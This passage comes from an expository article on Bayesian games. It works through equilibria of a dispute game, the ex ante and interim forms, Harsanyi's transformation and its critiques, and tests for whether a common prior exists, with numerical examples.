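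The order of the players doesn't affect these numbers, but it does affect the number of decision points. Suppose there are ten states, player 1 has 2 actions and player 2 has 50. If player 1 goes first, the players have 10 + 10 × 2 = 30 decision points between them. If player 2 goes first, they have 10 + 10 × 50 = 510. Putting the players with the fewest actions first therefore saves work.

### Equilibria of the dispute

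Player 1 has two strategies, f and y. Player 2 has four, which two letters can describe: fy, for example, means "fight if strong, yield if weak". If player 1 fights and player 2 follows fy, the payoffs are −1 and 1 with probability α, and 1 and 0 with probability 1 − α. Player 1's expected payoff is −α + (1 − α) = 1 − 2α, and player 2's is α. The same calculation fills the whole matrix:

| | ff | fy | yf | yy |
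|---|---|---|---|---|
| **f** | 1 − 2α, 2α − 1 | 1 − 2α, α | 1, α − 1 | 1, 0 |
| **y** | 0, 1 | 0, α | 0, 1 − α | 0, 0 |

Let α be strictly between 0 and 1. A strong player 2 gets 1 from fighting and 0 from yielding, whatever player 1 does, so player 2 must choose ff or fy in equilibrium. Against either strategy, player 1 gets 1 − 2α from fighting and 0 from yielding. The weak type's choice makes no difference to player 1, because player 1 gets 1 from fighting a weak opponent whether that opponent fights or yields.

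If α < 1/2, then 1 − 2α is positive and player 1 fights. A weak player 2 would get −1 from fighting back, so they yield. The only equilibrium is (f, fy).

If α > 1/2, then 1 − 2α is negative and player 1 yields. A weak player 2 now gets 1 by fighting, because player 1 doesn't resist. The only equilibrium is (y, ff). Osborne's (2023) *Solution manual for An Introduction to Game Theory* gives the same two equilibria.

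When α = 1/2, player 1 is indifferent and there are infinitely many equilibria. If player 1 fights with probability q, a weak player 2 gets (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q from fighting. The weak type therefore fights if q is below 1/2, yields if q is above 1/2, and may do either at q = 1/2.

A weak player 2 knows the state, but their best action still depends on α. When α rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the weak player's own situation doesn't change, but player 1 stops fighting, so the weak player starts fighting.

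Solving the game separately for each state would give a wrong answer, as Narahari also warns. If both players knew player 2 was strong, player 1 would yield and player 2 would fight. If both knew player 2 was weak, player 1 would fight and player 2 would yield. Combining these answers would require player 1 to act differently at two points in the same information set.

### Ex ante and interim equilibrium

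In the tree, players compare complete strategies by their ex ante payoffs, the payoffs they expect before nature moves. Real players usually choose after learning their type, at the interim stage. Both approaches lead to the same equilibria.

Fix the strategies of everyone except player i, and let s₋ᵢ(ω) be the list of actions that those strategies prescribe in state ω. The interim payoff of type tᵢ from an action aᵢ is

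Vᵢ(aᵢ | tᵢ) = Σ p(ω | tᵢ) uᵢ(aᵢ, s₋ᵢ(ω), ω),

where the sum runs over the states in the cell τᵢ⁻¹(tᵢ). A list of strategies is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every type tᵢ, the action sᵢ(tᵢ) gives the highest interim payoff available to that type.

The ex ante payoff of a strategy sᵢ is a sum over all states:

Uᵢ(sᵢ) = Σ p(ω) uᵢ(sᵢ(τᵢ(ω)), s₋ᵢ(ω), ω).

Each state belongs to exactly one cell of player i's partition, so the terms can be grouped by type. Within the cell of tᵢ, player i always takes the action sᵢ(tᵢ), and p(ω) = P(tᵢ) p(ω | tᵢ), where P(tᵢ) is the prior probability of the type. Taking P(tᵢ) outside each group gives

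Uᵢ(sᵢ) = Σ P(tᵢ) Vᵢ(sᵢ(tᵢ) | tᵢ),

where the sum now runs over player i's types. The ex ante payoff is a weighted average of the interim payoffs. The proof has to show that a strategy maximises this average exactly when it maximises every interim payoff.

Suppose first that every type takes its best action. Then each Vᵢ is as high as possible. Since no weight is negative, no other strategy can have a higher average. If this holds for every player, the strategies are a Nash equilibrium of the tree.

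Now suppose some type tᵢ could gain g > 0 by switching to another action b. Let player i change the strategy for this type only. The terms for player i's other types stay the same because sᵢ(tᵢ) does not appear in them. The other players' actions also stay the same because those players do not see the change. The ex ante payoff rises by P(tᵢ) × g, which is positive, so the original strategy was not a best reply in the tree. In a Nash equilibrium of the tree, every type must therefore take its best action.

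Leyton-Brown and Wright describe this as maximising separately for each type. In the dispute, player 2's ex ante payoff from fy when player 1 fights is α × 1 + (1 − α) × 0. If the weak type fights instead, only the second term changes, from 0 to −(1 − α).

The argument also works for behaviour strategies, with Vᵢ averaged over the random actions. Since the tree is finite, it has an equilibrium in mixed strategies by Nash's theorem, and perfect recall lets players use behaviour strategies instead. Every finite Bayesian game with a common prior therefore has a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, although players may have to randomise.

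Harsanyi proved in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players Part II* (1968) that the Nash equilibria of the game with a chance move correspond to the "Bayesian equilibrium points" of the original game with incomplete information.

The equivalence does not settle what a strategy means for a player who already knows their type. A strong player 2 never has to decide what to do if weak. Osborne and Rubinstein suggest interpreting the actions a strategy assigns to a player's other types as what the other players believe that player would have done as those types. Player 1 needs such beliefs about both of player 2's types, even though player 2 has only one.

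Osborne and Rubinstein also note that a Bayesian game specifies more about preferences than is needed to find its equilibria. A player's choice of action doesn't change the probabilities of the states. If someone paid player 1 a bonus of 5 whenever player 2 was weak, this would add 5(1 − α) to player 1's expected payoff from both actions and leave the equilibria unchanged.

### Types with zero probability

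The second half of the proof requires P(tᵢ) to be positive. If P(tᵢ) is zero, the gain P(tᵢ) × g is also zero, so a bad action by that type doesn't lower the player's ex ante expected payoff. The posterior p(ω | tᵢ) is also undefined.

Setting α = 0 in the dispute shows what can go wrong. Player 2 is now certain to be weak, and the matrix becomes:

| | ff | fy | yf | yy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **f** | 1, −1 | 1, 0 | 1, −1 | 1, 0 |
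| **y** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

The pair (f, yy) is a Nash equilibrium because neither player can gain by changing strategy. But under yy, a strong player 2 would yield and get 0, when fighting would give 1. Nash equilibrium allows this because play never reaches the strong type's information set. The modeller can avoid the problem by deleting the strong type, which leaves player 2 with only two strategies.

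Deletion does not work when there is a continuum of types. If a bidder's valuation is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, each individual valuation has zero probability, so a strategy could include an absurd bid at exactly 0.7 without lowering the ex ante payoff. An ex ante equilibrium therefore guarantees good choices only outside a set of types with total probability zero.

### One player for each type

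Osborne and Rubinstein define equilibrium through a different game, in which every pair (i, tᵢ) is a separate player. The player (i, tᵢ) chooses one action from Aᵢ and receives the interim payoff Vᵢ. A Nash equilibrium of this game is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium by definition, since in both no type can gain by changing its action. Narahari calls this game the Selten game, after the economist Reinhard Selten.

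The dispute becomes a game with three players: player 1, strong player 2 and weak player 2. Player 1's payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs from playing against each of the other two. The strong and weak players never play each other, and neither one's payoff depends on what the other does. Each has two actions, whereas player 2 in the original game has four strategies.

Narahari works through a pricing game in this form. Company 2 secretly makes either product X, which is similar to company 1's product, or product Y, which is not. Company 1 assigns these possibilities probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Both companies then choose a low or a high price, and company 1 gets 1 if the prices match and 0 if they don't. Company 2's payoffs are:

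| Company 2's product and price | Company 1's price is low | Company 1's price is high |
|---|---|---|
| X, low | 2 | 4 |
| X, high | 1 | 3 |
| Y, low | 3 | 1 |
| Y, high | 4 | 2 |

Whatever company 1 does, company 2 does better with a low price if it makes X and a high price if it makes Y. Company 1 therefore expects a payoff of 0.6 from a low price and 0.4 from a high price, so it chooses the low price. If company 2 makes Y, the two prices differ, although both would have been high if company 1 had known the product.

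Battigalli, Catonini and De Vito (2025), in *Game Theory*, call the game with one player per type the interim strategic form, and the matrix of complete strategies the ex ante strategic form. The two have the same Nash equilibria, but they can give different results under other methods of analysis, such as iterated dominance, which repeatedly deletes any strategy that does worse than another strategy whatever the other players do.

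A small example shows how the difference arises. Player 1 has two equally likely types, which have no effect on payoffs, and player 2 chooses left or right. Player 1's payoffs are:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | 0 |
| Middle | 2 | 2 |
| Bottom | 0 | 3 |

In the interim form, none of player 1's actions is dominated by another. One type could choose top because it expects player 2 to play left, and the other could choose bottom because it expects player 2 to play right. In the ex ante form, the strategy "top for one type, bottom for the other" has an expected payoff of 1.5 whatever player 2 does, while "always middle" gives 2. Dominance therefore rules out the first strategy in the ex ante form but not in the interim form. Nash equilibrium avoids this discrepancy because both types respond to the same strategy of player 2.

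### When the tree is clumsier than the original

Leyton-Brown and Wright call the tree "cumbersome" for games with simultaneous moves, much as it is for an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. The tree needs an artificial order of moves, then dashed lines to cancel the effect of that order. Both the tree and the original game have one set of payoffs for each combination of state and actions, so the decision points and dashed lines make the tree larger without adding information.

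Listing complete strategies would give the bargaining game a matrix with 101¹⁰⁰ rows and as many columns, while the interim form has only 200 players with 101 actions each. Working type by type can also replace a large calculation with a short formula.

In a first-price auction, for example, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Suppose there are two bidders whose valuations are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A tree for this auction would need infinitely many branches at the root, because there are infinitely many possible valuations. If a rival always bids half their valuation, the rival's bid is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1/2. A bid b in that range wins with probability 2b, so a bidder with valuation v has an expected payoff of (v − b) × 2b. This is highest at b = v/2, so it is an equilibrium for both bidders to bid half their valuations. Battigalli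 and colleagues show that with n bidders, the fraction becomes (n − 1)/n.

Leyton-Brown and Wright point out that trees become worthwhile when players move in turn and sometimes observe one another's moves. Kuhn poker is such a game, since each player sees the other's bets, and the four-step conversion cannot produce its tree. In the dispute, suppose player 2 could see, before replying, whether player 1 had chosen to fight. The payoff table would stay the same, but the tree would lose both of player 2's dashed lines, giving player 2 four information sets and 2⁴ = 16 strategies.

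## Harsanyi's argument for an unseen chance move

The conversion starts from a Bayesian game whose description everyone knows. In the dispute, for example, player 1 knows the probability α that player 2 is strong. Players seldom know such a probability about a real opponent, and early game theorists mostly avoided this difficulty by assuming that it did not arise. As Morris (2018) recounts in *Taking Incomplete Information Seriously*, von Neumann and Morgenstern saw no way to avoid assuming that everyone is "completely informed about the physical characteristics of the situation". Harsanyi (1967) argued in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* that an unseen chance move could represent incomplete information, whose neglect he called "a major analytical deficiency".

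### Beliefs about beliefs

Suppose two firms compete on price and neither knows the other's costs. Firm 2's price depends on its costs, so firm 1 needs a belief about those costs to predict the price. Firm 2's price also depends on what firm 2 believes about firm 1's costs, so firm 1 needs a belief about that belief. By the same reasoning, firm 1 needs a belief about what firm 2 thinks firm 1 believes, and so on without end.

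A first-order belief is a probability distribution over the other player's possible payoff functions, and a second-order belief is a distribution over such distributions. Each player has to form more beliefs as the number of players grows. In a five-player game, each forms 4 first-order beliefs and 16 second-order ones. Harsanyi credited Aumann with overcoming the technical difficulties of defining these distributions, but still thought that any theory built on them would be extremely cumbersome.

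Harsanyi proposed replacing the firms' game with one that begins with four chance events. One event fixes firm 1's costs and finances, another fixes how much firm 1 finds out about firm 2, and the other two do the same for firm 2. Both firms know the joint probabilities of all four, but each sees only the two that concern it. The new game has complete but imperfect information, so the standard methods apply.

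The case for treating the new game as equivalent to the old one has four premises:

1. Any ignorance about the rules of a game amounts to ignorance about payoff functions.
2. Everything a player knows privately fits into one variable, the player's type.
3. A lottery over types can give every player the beliefs they hold in the real situation.
4. Players with the same beliefs, actions and payoffs should act in the same way.

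### Reducing all ignorance to ignorance about payoffs

Harsanyi listed three things that players may not know: the physical results of their actions, how much a player values those results, and which strategies a player can use. A payoff function combines the first two, since it gives the value a player places on the results of the actions.

Whether a player's ignorance concerns results or strategies depends partly on how the strategies are described. Suppose an army does not know how many guns the enemy has. If "fire half the guns" counts as a strategy, the army knows the enemy can use it but not how much damage it would do. If "fire 500 guns" counts as a strategy, the army does not know whether the enemy can use it. Harsanyi also treated ignorance about another player's information as ignorance about strategies, because players can make their actions depend on an event only if they learn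 whether it has happened.

Harsanyi turned unknown strategies into unknown payoffs by letting every player choose any strategy they might conceivably have. He gave the unavailable ones an extremely low payoff, so a rational player never uses them. This also keeps a player's list of actions the same in every state, as a Bayesian game requires.

It works less well if players are unsure of their own options. The bettor in the earlier example can ask to double the stake but does not know that the house accepts only after heads. If the house refuses, the ordinary bet stands. Betting on heads and asking to double therefore has an expected payoff of 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × (−1) = 1, compared with 1/3 for an ordinary bet on heads. If the modeller represents the refusal by a payoff of −1,000, the bettor will never ask. Here the modeller has to enter the payoff that would result if the player tried the action.

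A less obvious difficulty is that the transformation can make one player's best choice depend on how rational they expect another player to be. Suppose player 1 can guard an island, which lowers their payoff by 1, or rest, which leaves it unchanged. An attack on an unguarded island would lower it by 10. Player 2 has no boat, and player 1 knows this, so player 1 can safely rest whatever they think of player 2's judgement. In the transformed game, player 2 can attack but receives −1,000 for doing so. Player 1 should now rest only if the probability of such a senseless attack is below 1/10.

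To predict whether player 1 will rest, a third player needs a belief about player 1's confidence in player 2. *An epistemic analysis of the Harsanyi transformation* (Stuart and Hu, 2002) showed that the transformation can change what follows from irrationality unless there is common belief in rationality. Common belief in rationality means that everyone believes the players are rational, believes that the others believe it, and so on. The paper also showed how to avoid the problem with a model of beliefs by Aumann and Adam Brandenburger. The low payoffs cause no problem in ordinary equilibrium analysis, where every player is rational and expects the others to be.

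### Packing private information into a type

The next step is to write each payoff function as a formula that everyone knows, containing some numbers that not everyone knows. For instance, everyone may know that a firm's profit is its sales multiplied by the difference between its price and its unit cost, while only the firm knows the unit cost. If nobody knows a number, such as next summer's rainfall, each player uses the expected payoff over its possible values.

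Harsanyi then collected player i's private knowledge about payoffs in a vector aᵢ, and the numbers that describe player i's beliefs in a vector bᵢ. Together they form the player's type, cᵢ = (aᵢ, bᵢ). Two firms with identical costs therefore have different types if they hold different beliefs about their rival. A state is a list of the players' types.

For example, suppose each firm's costs are low or high, with these joint probabilities:

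| | Firm 2 has low costs | Firm 2 has high costs |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 has low costs** | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **Firm 1 has high costs** | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If firm 1 has low costs, it assigns probability 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 to firm 2 having low costs too. A low-cost firm 2 assigns 0.8 to firm 1 having low costs, and a high-cost firm 2 assigns 0.2. A low-cost firm 1 therefore assigns probability 0.8 to firm 2 holding the first belief and 0.2 to it holding the second. The four numbers also determine the beliefs at every higher level, so nobody needs to calculate them separately.

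This compact description requires both firms to know the table and to know that the other knows it. The assumption is stronger than it looks. If all four entries were 0.25, every type of each firm would assign probability 1/2 to the rival having low costs. Each firm would know exactly what the other believed about its costs, and these beliefs would be common knowledge. Morris accepts that a rich enough set of types can avoid such assumptions, but complains that economists "went straight back" to making them by working with small sets of types. The second premise is therefore sound as a way of storing information, but a model with two or three types per player still assumes a great deal about what the players know about one another.

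### Bayes-equivalence

Let G be the real game with incomplete information, and let G* be a game in which nature draws the types from a common prior p. Harsanyi called G and G* Bayes-equivalent if they meet three conditions:

1. Every player has the same strategies and the same possible types in both games.
2. The payoff functions are the same.
3. For every type tᵢ, the beliefs that player i actually holds about the other players' types equal the conditional probabilities p(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ), where t₋ᵢ is the list of the others' types.

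The third condition makes it possible to work backwards from beliefs to a lottery. Suppose the modeller knows only that each firm, whatever its costs, is 80% sure that its rival's costs are at the same level. Write p(LH) for the probability that firm 1 has low costs and firm 2 has high costs, and so on. The beliefs of the four types then require:

| Type | Condition |
|---|---|
| Firm 1, low costs | p(LL) = 4 × p(LH) |
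| Firm 1, high costs | p(HH) = 4 × p(HL) |
| Firm 2, low costs | p(LL) = 4 × p(HL) |
| Firm 2, high costs | p(HH) = 4 × p(LH) |

The first and third conditions imply that p(LH) and p(HL) are equal. The other two probabilities are each four times as large, and all four must add up to 1, so p(LH) = p(HL) = 0.1 and p(LL) = p(HH) = 0.4, as in the earlier table. Other beliefs can lead to equations with no solution, so the third premise holds only for some games. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III* discusses the case where no solution exists.

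None of the conditions concerns how the players really came to have their types. The lottery only has to reproduce their beliefs.

The equivalence also depends on whose point of view is used. Harsanyi started from one player's view of everyone's payoffs and beliefs, and warned that another player might see the situation differently. If the two firms disagree about how prices affect sales, each may construct a different G*, and one firm's lottery may not be equivalent to the real game for the other.

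### Acting on a hunch and acting on a known probability

Under Harsanyi's Postulate 1, a player should follow the same decision rule in G and G* if the two games are Bayes-equivalent for that player. He derived this from what he called the Bayesian hypothesis, that players assign probabilities to everything they do not know, except what depends on the players' own choices, and maximise their expected payoff. For such a player, a subjective probability of 0.8 affects a decision in the same way as a known frequency of 0.8.

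Many people do not choose this way. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. He observed that people often prefer to bet on the first urn whichever colour wins. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn fits both choices, because people who prefer the first urn when red wins should think that fewer than half the balls in the second are red, and if they also prefer it when black wins, they should think that fewer than half are black.

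This kind of caution can change the outcome of a game. In the dispute, fighting gives player 1 an expected payoff of 1 − 2α, and yielding gives 0. If a known lottery sets α at 0.4, fighting gives 0.2, so player 1 fights. Now suppose player 1 knows only that α is between 0.3 and 0.6 and judges each action by its worst expected payoff in that range. Fighting gives −0.2 in the worst case, when α is 0.6, so player 1 yields, and a weak player 2 can safely fight.

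*Incomplete Information Games with Multiple Priors* develops a theory for players of this kind in which each has a set of priors, and its examples show that attitudes to uncertainty affect the results. Epstein and Wang (1996), in *"Beliefs about Beliefs" without Probabilities*, laid foundations for Harsanyi-style games in which a hierarchy of preferences replaces the hierarchy of beliefs. Much of Harsanyi's approach therefore still works without the Bayesian hypothesis, except for the step of replacing unknown odds with a single known lottery.

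Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey raised a different challenge by taking the Bayesian view further. They held that a Bayesian player needs only a probability for each of the opponent's possible actions and has no use for solution concepts such as equilibrium. In *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, Harsanyi (1982) replied that this discards the important information that players are rational and expect one another to be rational. His reply is strongest when the players do have that expectation. When they don't, he claimed only that game theory could still be a useful guide.

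### Three ways to hold the lottery

Harsanyi described three versions of the lottery, which he regarded as essentially equivalent:

| Model | What chance does | What Harsanyi considered its price |
|---|---|---|
| Random-vector | Draws a type for each of n existing players | Players seem to exist for a while without knowing their own type |
| Prior-lottery | Draws n individuals, who already have types, from populations of potential players | It is not formally a game |
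| Posterior-lottery | Draws n active players after every possible type has chosen a strategy | Most of the players are fictitious |

The game tree represents the random-vector model. Harsanyi thought the prior-lottery model was closest to real life, because markets and societies bring together people who already have their costs, tastes and opinions. But the formal definition of a game fixes the players' identities before any move, including a chance move, so a lottery that selects the players cannot be part of the game.

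The posterior-lottery model, which Selten suggested to Harsanyi, is the Selten game with a lottery that decides which types take part. In the two-firm example, the four players are a low-cost and a high-cost version of each firm. All four name a price before chance selects one version of each firm, with the probabilities in the table. The two versions not selected receive nothing. In Myerson's bargaining game, 198 of the 200 players would not be selected in any one play.

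A player whom chance selects with probability r receives r times the expected payoff of a player who is certain to take part. If α = 0.4 in the dispute, fighting is worth 0.4 to a strong player 2 who may be left out, compared with 1 to one who is certain to take part. Yielding is worth 0 in both cases, so fighting remains best. Multiplying all of a player's payoffs by the same positive number never changes which action is best, and the modeller can undo the scaling by dividing the payoffs by r.

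Despite the model's name, the draw could just as well come before the choices, as Harsanyi noted, provided the active players did not learn which types they faced. The Selten game differs from the random-vector model mainly in counting every possible type as a player, rather than only the n people. It can also be used when no common prior fits the players' beliefs.

### The objection to the ex ante stage

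Card players exist before the deal and can discuss what they would do with each hand. But a chess player who would be content with a draw was not assigned that preference by a random draw of types. There was never a time before the game when the player knew the odds of being ambitious or cautious but not which they were. In such cases the ex ante stage, before players learn their types, is fictional, and it is unclear what the prior probability of one's own type could mean.

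Battigalli (2023), in *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*, distinguishes genuine incomplete information from asymmetric information about a real chance move, and notes that the same mathematical structure can represent both. The formulas therefore do not show whether the ex ante stage is real. According to *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, the prior stage becomes meaningless if types are read as hierarchies of beliefs. Dekel and Gul, in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, argue that even good reasons to assume the players share a model of the situation are not reasons to give them a prior over its states.

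Harsanyi had two answers. The first was that the lottery is a simplified picture of the social process that produced the situation, as seen by an outside observer who knows exactly what all the players know in common. This observer doesn't know a particular firm's costs but can give the probability of each combination of costs. This is plausible for firms in a large industry or bidders at regular auctions, where records of similar cases could support the probabilities. It is much less plausible for two governments in an unprecedented crisis, because there is no population from which the governments could have been drawn.

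His second answer was to use the Selten game, in which every player can know their own type from the start. It removes the period of ignorance but adds the fictitious players.

Battigalli calls the draw "only a metaphor". Players do not start out equally ignorant and then learn their types, but equilibrium analysis can treat them as if they did, even if their priors differ. Suppose player 1 believes that player 2 is strong with probability 0.4, while player 2's own prior for being strong is 0.9. Player 2's prior affects only how their ex ante payoff weights the strong and weak types. It does not change either type's best action, so the equilibria stay the same. This holds for any prior player 2 has about their own strength that is strictly between 0 and 1.

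The metaphor is more of a problem when a conclusion depends on those weights, as claims about ex ante efficiency do. An outcome is ex ante efficient if no other feasible outcome would raise one player's expected payoff before the draw without lowering another's. If there was no draw, nobody ever had these expected payoffs. Dekel and Gul list ex ante efficiency and the common prior among the ideas their doubts affect.

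### Binding agreements

The weights also matter when players can make agreements that they cannot later break. Suppose two partners can share 100 if they agree on a division and get nothing otherwise. One of them must pay half of their share in tax, and both know which one. A modeller represents this as the result of a fair coin toss and compares two agreements:

| Agreement | Untaxed partner keeps | Taxed partner keeps | Each partner's average before the toss |
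|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| Untaxed partner takes everything | 100 | 0 | 50 |

Before the toss, both partners would prefer the second agreement, because it avoids the tax and each has the same chance of receiving the money. But once the taxed partner knows they are taxed, they have no reason to sign, because they get nothing from it. If the toss exists only in the model, neither partner could ever have accepted the gamble.

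Nash equilibrium avoids this problem because each type chooses its own best action and gives up nothing for the benefit of another type. The second agreement depends on such a sacrifice, because the taxed type of each partner agrees to receive nothing so that the untaxed type can have 100. This exchange is attractive only to someone who might still turn out to be either type.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern held that players can safely base their choices on a game's normal form. For a Bayesian game, this is the ex ante strategic form, which contains averages like those in the last column. A theory of bargaining that relies on it will therefore select the second agreement. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players Part II* gives a numerical example of a two-person cooperative game in which the normal form is similarly unsatisfactory. Harsanyi argued that this is because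 the normal form assumes "immediate commitment", as if players could bind themselves before learning their types, whereas a Bayesian game should have "delayed commitment".

He therefore proposed a semi-normal form, which keeps the complete strategies but lists each type's conditional expected payoff separately. For the two partners, it would show the 100 and the 0 instead of the average of 50. If they really signed a contract before a coin toss decided who would be taxed, the average would be the right figure, and they would have good reason to let the untaxed partner take everything.

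## When no single chance move fits the players' beliefs

Each branch at nature's move has only one probability, so the game can be converted to a tree only if the players have a common prior. The two firms that were each 80% sure of their rival's costs had a common prior, but changing the beliefs of just one type can leave the players without one.

### The product test

Suppose player 1 has types a and b, and player 2 has types c and d. Let p₁(c | a) be the probability that type a assigns to player 2 being type c, with the other conditional probabilities defined similarly, and assume that all of them are positive. The four pairs of types form a loop, ac–ad–bd–bc–ac. Adjacent pairs share a type, and the player of that type cannot tell them apart.

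If there is a common prior p, type a's beliefs come from dividing p(ac) and p(ad) by the same total, so the ratio of the beliefs equals p(ac)/p(ad). Each type fixes one ratio in this way:

- Type a: p₁(c | a) / p₁(d | a) = p(ac) / p(ad)
- Type d: p₂(a | d) / p₂(b | d) = p(ad) / p(bd)
- Type b: p₁(d | b) / p₁(c | b) = p(bd) / p(bc)
- Type c: p₂(b | c) / p₂(a | c) = p(bc) / p(ac)

When the four equations are multiplied together, every prior probability on the right cancels. A common prior therefore requires that

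[p₁(c | a) / p₁(d | a)] · [p₂(a | d) / p₂(b | d)] · [p₁(d | b) / p₁(c | b)] · [p₂(b | c) / p₂(a | c)] = 1.

The condition is also sufficient. If ac has a weight of 1, type a's ratio gives the weight of ad, type d's ratio then gives the weight of bd, and type b's ratio gives the weight of bc. These weights fit the beliefs of types a, b and d by construction, and they fit type c's beliefs exactly when the product is 1. Dividing the weights by their sum gives the prior.

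| Beliefs | Ratios for a, d, b, c | Product | Common prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every type gives each of the other player's types 1/2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1/4 for each pair |
| The same, except that a gives c 2/3 | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | None |

With the beliefs in the bottom row, the construction gives ac a weight of 1 and the other three pairs 1/2 each. But type c thinks a and b are equally likely, so ac and bc would need equal weights.

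### How often beliefs pass the test

The same method, multiplying the ratios along a chain of linked states, works for any finite number of players and states. When all the probabilities within players' cells are positive, a common prior exists if and only if any two chains between the same two states give the same product. Hellman and Samet (2012), in *How common are common priors?*, credit the method to Harsanyi for games whose states are lists of types and to Rodrigues-Neto for the general case.

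The shortest loop has two states. If two bettors look at the same covered coin and one gives heads a probability of 2/3 while the other gives it 1/2, the product around the loop is 2 instead of 1. People who see exactly the same things therefore need identical beliefs for a single chance move to fit them.

If there is no loop, any beliefs fit some prior. In the train example, Ben's beliefs fix the ratio of "on time" to "slightly late", and Ann's fix the ratio of "slightly late" to "very late". No further condition links these states, so some prior satisfies both ratios. Any beliefs also fit some prior in the dispute, because only player 1 is uncertain about the state.

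Chains also show that the beliefs fix all the ratios within a cell of the meet, so each cell has at most one prior. The beliefs leave the ratios between cells free, since what Ann and Ben believe while the train is running does not depend on how likely a cancellation was. This is why *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III* describes the prior as "essentially unique".

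When at least two players have several types each and every combination of types is a state, loops are unavoidable. In the example with types a, b, c and d, the beliefs have four free numbers, one for each type, while a prior over the four pairs has only three. With ten types for each of two players, the beliefs have 180 free numbers and a prior has only 99. Hellman and Samet prove that the consistent beliefs then form a nowhere dense set, so an arbitrarily small change can make consistent beliefs inconsistent. Their result is about which beliefs are possible and does not show how people form them, so players who had learned from the same statistics could still have consistent beliefs.

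### Bets that every type accepts

Inconsistent beliefs create opportunities to bet. Suppose type a gives c probability 2/3, all the other beliefs are 1/2, and the players consider these payments:

| Types | Player 2 pays player 1 |
|---|---|
| ac | 6 |
| ad | −9 |
| bd | 8 |
| bc | −7 |

Type a expects to gain 2/3 × 6 − 1/3 × 9 = 1. Type b expects (8 − 7)/2 = 1/2, type c expects (7 − 6)/2 = 1/2, and type d expects (9 − 8)/2 = 1/2. Every type wants to bet, although one player's gain is the other's loss.

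This could not happen with a common prior. The payments cancel in every state, so under a single distribution the two players' expected gains before learning their types must add up to zero. If every type expected a gain, both of these expected gains would be positive and could not add up to zero.

Hellman and Pintér (2025), in *Consistent Beliefs without Common Prior*, call a bet agreeable if every type expects a strict gain, and acceptable if no type expects a loss and at least one expects a gain. They start from a theorem Morris proved in the early 1990s, which says that with finitely many states, a common prior that gives every type positive probability exists exactly when there is no acceptable bet. An observer can therefore detect inconsistency from the players' behaviour, without asking them about a time before they knew their types.

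### Separate probabilities at the same chance move

A modeller can keep the tree and write one probability per player on each of nature's branches, in line with the separate priors in Osborne and Rubinstein's definition. For the inconsistent beliefs, the branches could carry these numbers:

| Branch | Player 1's probability | Player 2's probability |
|---|---|---|
| ac | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| ad | 1/6 | 1/4 |
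| bc | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| bd | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Player 1's column gives a and b equal weight, but any positive weights would leave the information sets unchanged, because those sets depend on the observation functions and not on the probabilities.

Most of the equilibrium theory still holds. The proof that ex ante and interim equilibrium coincide weights player i's types by player i's own prior, so the other players' priors can differ. Each player can still fill in a matrix of ex ante payoffs, and Nash's theorem applies to any finite matrix. Mixed and behaviour strategies are also still interchangeable under perfect recall, because that result holds for any probabilities at the chance move.

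Suppose each player can pay for a shared alarm, which is worth 1 to each of them if at least one pays. Paying costs types a and c 0.4 and types b and d 1.2, so b and d never pay. Type c gets 0.6 by paying. If it doesn't pay, it gets at most 1/2, the probability it gives to type a, so it always pays. Type a also gets 0.6 by paying, but it gets 2/3 by not paying, because it gives type c probability 2/3. In the only equilibrium, therefore, only type c pays. If type a instead gave c probability 1/2, it would pay as well.

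Kojevnikov and Song (2025), in *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors*, study a similar game with a continuum of costs. Each player expects the other's cost to be close to their own, but the players differ in how close they expect it to be. No common prior fits these beliefs, but Kojevnikov and Song find an equilibrium in which each player pays when their cost is below a cutoff.

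The players' expected payoffs can no longer be compared or added as if they came from one distribution. In the bet, player 1 expects to gain 3/4 before learning their type and player 2 expects to gain 1/2, so the expected payoffs do not sum to zero even though the game is zero-sum. The modeller also cannot predict how often each ending will occur from the tree alone, and would need to decide whose probabilities are right or supply others.

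### One player for each type, or different payoffs

The Selten game, in which each type is a player, needs no prior, because a type's interim payoff depends only on its own beliefs. With finitely many types and actions, the game has an equilibrium, and its equilibria are the same as those of the tree with separate priors. When no single prior fits the players' beliefs, the game loses only Harsanyi's lottery for choosing which types take part, because that lottery requires a single probability for each combination of types.

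Kojevnikov and Song show that an ordinary tree is still possible if the modeller changes the payoffs. Choose a distribution ν in which the players' types are independent, and multiply player i's payoff for each combination of types by

pᵢ(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) / ν(t₋ᵢ).

With the inconsistent beliefs and ν equal to 1/4 for every pair, this multiplies player 1's payoffs by (2/3)/(1/2) = 4/3 at ac and by (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3 at ad. All other payoffs stay the same. In the alarm game, type a's expected payoff is now 1/2 × 4/3 = 2/3 from relying on c and 1/2 × 0.8 + 1/2 × 0.4 = 0.6 from paying, both the same as before.

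The new game has a common prior and the same Bayesian equilibria as the old one, but its payoffs no longer measure how much the players value the endings. At ac, the bet would give player 1 a payoff of 8 while player 2 loses only 6. The conversion therefore needs a common prior only if the payoffs must keep their original meaning.

With infinitely many types, an equilibrium may not exist. Kojevnikov and Song show that, under some technical conditions, one exists if payoffs are continuous in the actions and there is a distribution ν with independent types such that every event with probability zero under ν also has probability zero under each type's beliefs. Such a ν always exists when the type sets are finite or countable. It doesn't exist if all players see the same number drawn from a continuum, because each type is then certain of one exact value and no distribution can give positive probability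 to all of them. Such a game may still have an equilibrium, but some games without such a ν have none.

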